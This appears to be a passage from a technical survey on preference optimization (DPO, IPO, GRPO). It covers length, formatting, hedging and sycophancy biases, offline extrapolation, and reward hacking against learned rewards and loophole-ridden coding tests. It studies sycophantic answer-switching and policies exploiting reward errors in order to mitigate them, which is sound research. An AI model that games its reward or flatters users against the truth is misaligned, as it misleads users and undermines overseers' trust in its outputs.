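$$\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu}{v}\cdot v=\frac{\mu}{\beta}$$

For the summaries, $\mu$ is 2.7 tokens, so the average summary grows by about 5 tokens with $\beta=0.5$, by 27 with $\beta=0.1$ (from roughly 37 tokens to 64), and by 54 with $\beta=0.05$. A real run may stop short of this optimum, and length gets less weight if other features explain part of the lead. But the estimate has the right order of magnitude, and it assumes no error in the labels beyond a slight preference for longer summaries.

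The labels support the direction of this change much better than its extent. Among summaries of ordinary length, annotators preferred the longer one slightly more often. Lengths in the dataset have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, so a summary 27 tokens above average is about two standard deviations out, and annotators compared few summaries of that length. They might have found it too long, but the policy still writes it because the implicit reward keeps rising with length at the same rate where comparisons are scarce. The policy inherits the preference for longer summaries from the data and extrapolates it to summaries longer than almost any in the data.

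### Implicit reward and length

Park and colleagues looked for this extrapolation in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as an online policy exploits a separate reward model.

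However, some of this correlation would appear in any trained policy. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. When the policy writes the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence at that point in the text. Longer answers therefore accumulate more implicit reward even if training changed only the choice of words. Tokens in the dataset's answers need not add a positive amount, so part of the contrast between the two sets would also appear without a length bias. The doubling in length is stronger evidence of such a bias.

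In their 2024 study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression on Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained to summarize. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the other two. It also explained more at every size when the KL budget was tighter, which kept the policy closer to the reference during training. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

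This result and the finding that a smaller $\beta$, which loosens the budget, gives longer answers can both hold. The regression measures the share of the reward that length explains, and a tight budget can raise that share while keeping answers short. Under a tight budget, training changes the policy only a little, and length accounts for more of the change.

The form of the DPO loss may add to the effect. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the loss on 1,000 pairs by the length gap between winner and loser, and found that DPO prioritizes pairs with a longer winner. Its variant of DPO gives later tokens less weight, which reduced the imbalance and helped control output length.

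### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues add a length penalty to the objective that DPO solves. If each token costs $\alpha$, the optimal policy maximizes $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

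The term penalizes length despite its plus sign because it attributes part of the annotators' choice to length in advance, so the policy is fitted only to the rest. For the two router answers, with their 200 and 40 words treated as tokens and $\alpha=0.01$, the extra term is 1.6 if the long answer won. At the start of training, this pair has a weight of 0.17 in the update, instead of 0.5 under ordinary DPO. If the short answer won, the weight is 0.83. If the longer answer wins 83% of such pairs, the updates balance and the policy learns no preference between the two lengths.

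GPT-4 judged the resulting models by comparing their answers with the datasets' preferred ones. At the same $\beta$, the penalty shortened answers considerably without a statistically significant change in win rate. When Park and colleagues compared models whose answers had the same average length, those with a small $\beta$ and a penalty did better than those with a large $\beta$ and no penalty, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of the penalty.

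One dialogue experiment followed training over two epochs (two passes through the data). Within the first tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers and reached its best win rate. After that, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not. In the two-weight model, an early rise in the length weight can reverse later in training, but here the answers only became longer. The model with a length penalty improved throughout and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

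The length penalty has to be set by hand, and a large one also discourages useful length. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the Ling models, reports that length regularization helped control verbosity but risked penalizing the longer responses that complex tasks need. The penalty also does not remove overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates still rose and then fell as the policy drifted, and that under a tight KL budget the penalized model did worse than the unpenalized one.

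Correcting preference data for length bias can also create a bias against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct solution (477 words on average). An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance at choosing the unpadded correct solution over the wrong one, but it usually chose the padded correct solution over the wrong one. Several newer reward models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. If they are right, the new bias is also inherited from the data.

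### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Formatting can make an answer more useful, as when a numbered list makes instructions easier to follow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, a combination of several datasets used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time.

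Bharadwaj and colleagues then asked a language model to write versions of the same answer with and without a list, and showed 100 such pairs to people. Reward models trained on the Skywork data chose the list about 90% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Training the reward models to favour lists less raised their disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs. For these short questions, at least, much of the preference for lists reflects what readers want. That preference may be a poor guide for questions that call for a connected argument.

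Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with 200 pairs for each format. They took answers that contained the format and removed it, leaving the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, with a list in 76%, with a link in 87% and with an emoji in 87%. They conclude that people also prefer bold text and lists, though less strongly, but do not share the preference for links and emojis.

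In the test, FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow pairs, favored bold text in 95.5% of cases, lists in 68.5% and links in 64.5%, but emojis in only 15%. This matches its training data, where bold text, lists and links are more common among preferred answers and emojis are more common among rejected ones. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus decides every comparison, so the 95.5% win rate need not mean that the reward model gives bold text a large bonus.

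Models trained offline do not always learn such correlations. Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to the implicit reward of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs. Lists are clearly more common among the preferred answers in that dataset, but Zephyr's implicit reward favoured the version with a list in exactly half of the cases. It favoured the version with links in 58%, with emojis in 26.5% and with bold text in 37.5%, although bold text is slightly more common among preferred answers. One possible reason is that lists and bold text in UltraFeedback accompany better content, and the model could fit the labels well enough from the content alone.

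Results from planted correlations vary as well. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared DPO with two other offline methods on data in which a spurious feature was present at a rate of either 10% or 90%. Performance often fell at the higher rate, but not always, and the most robust method depended on the task. A count of formatting in the labels is therefore a reason to test the trained policy, but cannot replace the test. (Zhang and colleagues also planted formatting biases in reward models and used them to train policies, which allows a direct comparison of offline and online training.)

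### Hedging and confidence

Annotators penalize expressions of doubt but do not clearly reward expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) searched four preference datasets for hedges such as "I think" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators preferred plain statements about 9% more often than either kind of phrase.

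Readers may already take a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment from the same paper, participants saw the beginning of an AI assistant's answer to a trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain and emphatic openings about 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. This fits Findeis and colleagues' Chatbot Arena results, in which more confident answers led by 10 points and answers that admitted more uncertainty trailed by 5.

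Annotators may favour confident answers because they misjudge which answers are correct. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors and a third rated how assertive each answer was. Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, though this could also be because good answers sound more assertive. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Crowdworkers also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer.

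Reward models show the same bias, sometimes much more strongly than the labels justify. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested the OpenAssistant reward model on short openings to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged statements implies that the plain one wins 99.7% of the time. If hedged texts win about 45.5% of their comparisons with plain ones, as the dataset counts suggest, the gap should be about 0.2 points. The labels probably explain why the reward model penalizes hedging but not the size of the penalty, since the short openings are unlike most of the training data.

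Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues put the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. Hedging usefully warns the reader when an answer is wrong but is unhelpful when the answer is right, so a good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one. All five reward models scored the hedged one lower. They also chose correct answers 22.6% less often on average when those answers were hedged.

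The dataset counts can be used to predict how offline training would affect hedging. With a reward gap of 0.18 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would divide the odds of hedging by $e^{1.8}$, or about six. A model that hedged in 5% of its answers would then hedge in fewer than 1%. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that hedges outnumbered emphatic phrases in base models and that the reverse was true after preference training. However, that training used a separate reward model, so the result does not test the prediction for DPO.

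### Agreement with the user

Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that preference models often favour answers that agree with the user over correct ones. Fein and colleagues found the same tendency in all five of their reward models. They used only questions that a reward model got right without any suggestion from the user, then added a wrong one. The reward models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

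The bias toward agreement is difficult to remove because agreeing is right when the user is right. Fein and colleagues tried deleting the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions this way without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people neutral and flattering versions of the same answer, and people chose the flattering one about half the time. Three proprietary language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. Labels from such judges could therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that human labels would not.

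### How neutral pairs can transfer agreement

A policy can also become more sycophantic when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

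About half of the DPO pairs were labelled without judging the answers individually. The larger of two Qwen models wrote every preferred answer, and the smaller one wrote every rejected answer. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone raised the trained model's rate to 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

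The DPO loss explains why the writers matter. Suppose model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers in random order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first is the preferred one:

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The policy can therefore lower its loss by becoming more like $C$ and less like $R$ in any way that separates their answers. Suppose the support company builds its pairs this way from simple router questions, and $C$ tends to back down when a customer wrongly insists that the router has no reset button. The policy may learn to do the same, even though no such customer appears in the data. The formula covers only prompts like those in the dataset,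 so whether the policy learns this depends on how the network generalizes.

Blank and colleagues tested the explanation with 15 further DPO runs that used different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters. Six other losses that use this contrast raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did.

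Checking the labels for agreement would have missed the problem. Blank and colleagues had a language model rate how far each answer endorsed the user's stated view. Agreement appeared in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time. By this count, the labels discourage sycophancy. But the check covers only the dataset's prompts, which almost never show a user challenging a correct answer. A regular-expression search found only 11 pairs with a factual correction by the user, and both answers in those pairs complied with it. The data therefore contain no direct examples of the two writers reacting differently to a challenge.

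Removing suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy either, although the same method had worked for another unwanted behaviour. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the internal difference between their two answers matched the change DPO had made to the model's behaviour under challenge, then removed the top 60,000. The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, since a random sample of about 75,000 pairs reproduced the full effect.

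The experiment may measure something broader than sycophancy. Some of the challenges tell the model to correct itself, so a model that follows instructions more closely would also switch answers more often. The larger Qwen model may have passed on this tendency to follow instructions, which is useful in other settings. In either case, the cause is the choice of models that wrote the answers, and Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar rates of sycophancy. The developers of Tülu 3 built their DPO data by having a judge select answers from a large pool of models, and sycophancy fell slightly during that stage. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the answers to the same prompts with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

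## Offline training can favour responses the dataset never mentions

Offline extrapolation is possible because the DPO loss depends only on how much training has changed the relative probability of the two responses in each pair, not on their total probability. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two router answers a probability of 1%, and the annotator preferred the long one. One trained policy gives the long answer 2% and the short one 0.2%. Another gives them 0.1% and 0.01%. Under both, the long answer is ten times as likely as the short one, so with $\beta=0.1$ both have a loss of 0.58, down from 0.69. But the second policy gives some other answer 99.9% of the time, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those other answers are good or bad.

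### Three responses and two contradictory labels

In their 2024 study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues reduce the problem to one prompt with three possible responses. The dataset contains two pairs with opposite labels: $y_1$ beats $y_2$ in one and loses to it in the other. The third response, $y_3$, appears in neither. If $m$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, the total loss is

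$$-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)$$

As with ties, this is lowest at $m=0$. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, every policy that also does so reaches the minimum. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches it, and so does one with (0, 0, 1), at least as a limit, since the implicit reward is undefined at a probability of exactly zero. The second policy always produces the response that was never compared with another.

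Their proposition generalizes this. Write each pair as a vector with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other response, and stack these vectors into a matrix $Q$. The loss depends on the policy only through $Q(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Infinitely many minima put weight on unlisted responses if two conditions hold:

- Some nonzero change to the log-probabilities of listed responses leaves every difference in $Q$ unchanged.
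- Every prompt has at least one response that is not in the data.

Any set of pairs meets the first condition, because lowering the log-probability of every listed response by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues consider the condition harder to satisfy and use contradictory labels to meet it. The labels are not needed for that, but they do give the loss a minimum, whereas with a single consistent pair the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

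### Whether training goes there

A bad minimum does no harm if training never reaches it. DPO wouldn't reach it in the three-response example, because training starts from the reference policy, where $m$ is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, raise a related objection to an earlier proof that DPO can fail. They argue that the proof changes the parameters of responses that have no samples, which gradient descent would not do. This objection is sound if every response has its own parameter, but in a language model all responses share parameters, so training on two of them changes the others.

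In the router example, suppose the reference policy writes the 200-word answer 45% of the time, the 40-word answer 45%, and an unlisted 600-word answer 10%. Training on the pair then multiplies the odds of the 200-word answer over the 40-word one by 2.2.

| Policy | 200 words, preferred | 40 words, rejected | 600 words, unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Trained, one parameter per answer | 63% | 28% | 9% |
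| Trained, one shared weight on length | 32% | 15% | 53% |

Both trained policies have the same loss. When the answers have separate parameters, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the unlisted one barely changes. When they share a weight on length, the unlisted answer gains the most probability because it is the longest, and even the preferred answer becomes less likely.

A real network falls between these cases. It cannot reach an arbitrary minimum, because it starts at the reference policy and generalizes from one response to similar ones. Much of this generalization is useful, because a trained policy rarely repeats a dataset response word for word. Offline training can therefore improve the policy's writing only by raising the probability of responses outside the dataset that share the winning responses' good qualities. Extrapolation fails when the shared quality stops being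 good or was never the reason those responses won.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a decision tree in which the policy makes one of three choices at each state, much as a language model picks one token after another. They first trained it to imitate three paths, then applied offline preference training with a single pair that ranked one of those paths above another. With DPO and two other losses, the network moved substantial probability to paths outside the pair, often to just a few of them. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave different results, as one would expect if the loss does not determine a single outcome. Training on one pair is an extreme case, but a real dataset also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

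### Falling likelihood of preferred responses

During DPO training, the probability of preferred responses often falls along with that of rejected ones. Some decline is normal, so a fall by itself is not direct evidence of harmful extrapolation.

The reference policy has usually learned to imitate the preferred responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble its own samples. Their average implicit reward, divided by $\beta$, is then approximately

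$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

which is zero at the start and negative after any change. Suppose the reference policy writes two kinds of good answer equally often, and training shifts it to writing one kind 90% of the time. The average log-probability of its old answers falls by 0.51, although every answer it writes is still good.

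Rafailov and colleagues found that as the likelihood of preferred responses fell, win rates first rose and then declined. A falling likelihood therefore doesn't show that training has gone wrong, although a large fall may be a warning.

### The Pythia experiments

Their main experiment looked for overoptimization in summarization. Rafailov and colleagues trained the Pythia models from their length regression, which have 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. If $z$ is the difference in implicit reward between winner and loser, the losses are:

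- **DPO:** $-\log\sigma(z)$, which keeps falling as the margin grows.
- **IPO:** $(z-1)^2$, which penalizes a margin that is too large as well as one that is too small.
- **SLiC:** $\max(0,1-z)$, which stops pushing once the margin reaches 1.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. Across the settings, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference policy increased. The 1-billion-parameter model declined soonest. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

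Runs with a loose KL budget often reached their best win rate after only a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. Training had not yet repeated any pair, so the models were not simply memorizing repeated examples. The pattern also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues.

The usual training statistics did little to predict the quality of new responses. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A policy can therefore write poor responses even when its implicit reward ranks the dataset's responses well.

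### Is this reward hacking?

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined for offline methods. DPO never queries a separate reward model, yet the results follow a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to online reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ measures quality, using win rates in place of the gold reward, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the result establishes that quality rises and then falls with distance, not that the cause is the same as in online training.

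Under one interpretation in the paper, offline training resembles online training because it also depends on reward estimates for unseen text. The network's output for each next token is treated as an estimate of the reward still to come. The value of a partly written answer is then a soft maximum of these estimates over all possible next tokens, including many that no dataset response uses at that point. If the network overestimates one of them, the value of the partly written answer rises. A smaller $\beta$ brings the soft maximum closer to a true maximum, which makes it more sensitive to overestimates. Rafailov and colleagues did not test whether such overestimates caused the decline in win rates.

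The late stages of these runs count as reward hacking if the term covers any case in which a learned objective improves while quality falls, but not if the policy has to find an error by trying it out. The win rates alone are not enough to identify the failure, because the models had inherited a preference for length from the same data, which can hurt quality too. Only the decision tree was small enough to track the probability of every response missing from the dataset.

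### A stronger penalty on large changes

DPO can change the policy a lot even where the reference policy needs no improvement. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that if losses of this type improve the policy on some prompts, they make it worse on others where it was already optimal. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and the reference policy already produces them in that proportion. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO optimum produces A 98.9% of the time. This is a fault only if the goal is to reproduce the mix of human preferences. The KL-penalized objective from which DPO is derived is designed to increase reward, so it favours the more popular answer by design.

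Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to control errors on responses that the data barely cover. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ itself, rather than of its logarithm. The derivation of DPO then gives almost the same loss, with a new implicit reward:

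$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

An error in the reward multiplies a response's odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the error under the KL penalty alone, but roughly linearly with the added penalty. For the three-point error on answers that open with "Splendid", the added penalty reduces this factor from about 400 to 5 at $\beta=0.5$, and from 163,000 to 11 at $\beta=0.25$.

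Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO can favour a response missing from its data. The reference policy produces a safe answer half the time and each of two rare answers 5% of the time. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5, one rare answer has a reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0. The learner chooses between two reward functions that differ only in which rare answer they rate highly. With ten preference pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears, in which case the data can't distinguish the two functions and the learner may pick the wrong one. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO would then produce the zero-reward rare answer 94% of the time, while the chi-squared version would produce it 26% of the time and the safe answer 72%. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the safe answer. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop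 to the restricted set of reward functions.

They also prove that, given enough preference pairs, the chi-squared method does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee requires the data to cover every policy training could produce. They then compare the two methods by training Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, using GPT-4o to judge the summaries.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | DPO win rate | Chi-squared win rate |
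|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The penalty made no significant difference at the usual setting of one epoch and $\beta=0.05$. It mattered when training was long or $\beta$ was small, and it prevented DPO from collapsing at $\beta=0.005$. It did not remove overoptimization altogether, since the win rate at $\beta=0.05$ still fell after the second epoch.

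### Giving less weight to pairs the policy has left behind

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* attributes over-optimization to the source of the training responses. Close to the reference policy, the DPO loss splits into a term that favours preferred responses and a squared term that penalises large margins between responses. If the current policy generates the responses, the squared term acts as a KL penalty and limits drift from the reference policy. On a fixed dataset, it only limits the margins between responses in that dataset.

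The paper also argues that the squared term pushes probability out of the data as the policy drifts. One part of its formula does lower the probability of the responses in the data, but another part offsets this. If training has lowered the probability of all these responses by the same factor, the two parts cancel, and the squared term moves no probability into or out of the data.

The remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by

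$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

with a cap on $w$ so that a few pairs cannot dominate. This weighting, called importance sampling, makes old responses count as often as they would if the current policy had written them. If both router answers have fallen to a tenth of their original probability, their pair counts for only a hundredth as much. Training slows down as the policy leaves the data behind, which the paper compares to early stopping. The weights say nothing about the quality of unlisted responses, so they can limit drift but not steer it.

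In a summarization test with Llama 3.2 3B, a gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. With importance sampling, the win rate kept improving or held steady over two epochs, at a much lower KL divergence. The benefit was smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, where GPT-4 preferred the model's answers over the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time with importance sampling, 71.1% with DPO and 67.2% with the chi-squared method.

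### Responses that appear only once

Poor coverage can also cause problems when a response does appear in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian study responses so rare that a single chance label determines what the policy learns about them. In Type I reward hacking, the policy comes to favour a bad response that was preferred by chance. In Type II, the policy stops producing a good response that was rejected by chance, even if the reference policy already wrote it often.

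Their proof for Type I uses a good response with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. Each of the dataset's $N$ pairs has a $1/N$ chance of comparing these two. The chance that exactly one pair compares them is at least 37%, and the bad response then wins 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. So there is at least a 10% chance that the only evidence about the bad response is wrong. When that happens, DPO, IPO and, for small $\beta$, the chi-squared method lose more than 0.15 in expected reward compared with the best available policy, however large $N$ is. A similar construction for Type II gives a loss of more than 0.1.

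These failures come from bad luck in the comparisons of a particular response, which more comparisons of that response would average out. They differ from offline extrapolation in the strict sense because the response is in the data, and from inherited exploits because no pattern links the response to winning. An inherited exploit, such as one that comes from annotators favouring length, would persist even with more labels from the same annotators.

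For Type I, Rashidinejad and Tian add a term that raises the likelihood of preferred responses, so a single lucky win has little influence compared with many wins by a well-covered response. Huang and colleagues prove that adding such a term to DPO does not, in general, prevent overoptimization. For Type II, Rashidinejad and Tian let each label drift toward the policy's current preference. The policy learns common comparisons before their labels have moved far, but the labels of rare comparisons move first, so on those the policy stays close to where it started. In real datasets, almost every exact pair occurs once, so which of these happens presumably depends on how many similar pairs the network has seen.

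Their full method, POWER-DL, also adjusts for response length. They tested it on Llama 3 8B using prompts from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. One setup used existing pairs of responses written by other models. In the other, the initial model wrote the responses, and those a reward model scored highest and lowest formed each pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

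| Method | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own pairs | UltraFeedback, own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO with added likelihood term | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| Chi-squared | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL did best in all four settings, but we can't tell from a benchmark win rate how much of the gain came from better handling of rare responses. Keeping the likelihood of preferred responses from falling was not enough on its own, except in one setting. The chi-squared method did about as well as DPO on the model's own pairs but much worse on existing pairs. This is consistent with the method's theory, which assumes that the reference policy generated the responses. When other models generated them, staying close to the reference policy does not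 keep the trained policy close to the data.

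## How a policy finds errors in a live reward model

Online training scores fresh responses, so it can correct the drift of offline training where the reward model is right. But it also makes responses that the reward model overrates more common.

### One update

GRPO reinforces the responses that beat their group's average score and suppresses the rest, and the changed policy then writes the next group. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a variant in which the push on response $j$, called its advantage, is its score minus the average score of the group's $K$ responses:

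$$A_j=r(x,y_j)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r(x,y_k)$$

The table shows a group of four answers to the router question. The reward model scores the first three correctly but gives the fourth three points too many because that answer opens with "Splendid".

| Answer | True quality | Score | Advantage by quality | Advantage by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fix | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Fix with a vague step | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.65 |
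| Fix with a missing step | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.85 |
| "Splendid" and no fix | 0.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | +1.75 |

The error reverses three of the four signs, so the update makes the worst answer more likely. It also makes the best answer less likely, because the inflated score raises the group's average above the best answer's score.

Ono and colleagues assume that wrong signs like these often cause reward hacking. In their summarization runs, the share of responses with a wrong sign grew during training. A feedback loop would produce this growth, because each update moves the policy further from the responses that annotators compared, and the reward model makes more mistakes as that distance increases.

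After the policy first draws an overrated answer by chance, that answer's probability grows slowly. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of an exploit that scores $g$ points more than every other answer. If the exploit's current probability is $p$, the average update to its log-odds is proportional to $g\,p(1-p)$. Rare exploits therefore get little reinforcement, and about half of the training needed to go from 0.1% to 50% is needed just to reach 0.2%. As a result, an exploit can seem to become common suddenly even though it has been spreading for a long time.

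In coding experiments, how soon a policy came to exploit its reward depended on both training settings and chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs that used the same loop as training against a preference reward model, but the reward came from automatic tests with loopholes. The researchers recorded when at least half of the responses used a loophole. Models that used the loophole more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner. Sampling more responses per prompt made it happen earlier, and the learning rate and the order of the prompts also affected the timing. Even runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

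Deng and colleagues also built a simple simulator of the loop, which repeatedly draws behaviours at random from their current probabilities and adjusts those probabilities according to what it drew. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median takeover point of a 4-billion-parameter model under new settings. Its predictions were off by 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs with the same settings were off by 23.5%.

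### Choosing a high score also chooses a high error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as $V+X$, where $V$ is a response's true quality and $X$ is the error. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so training for high scores favours both kinds of response.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of a response with score $u$ is

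$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X=u]=u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

When the error varies as much as the quality, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Half of the apparent gain is error, but responses with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone cannot make the gold reward fall.

Rare, large errors in a reward model can cause stronger selection to lower quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except for a random one in 10,000, which gets ten extra points. The highest-scoring 1% of responses have an average quality of 2.6, and the top 0.1% have an average of 3.1. The top 0.01% are almost exactly the overrated responses, whose average quality is zero.

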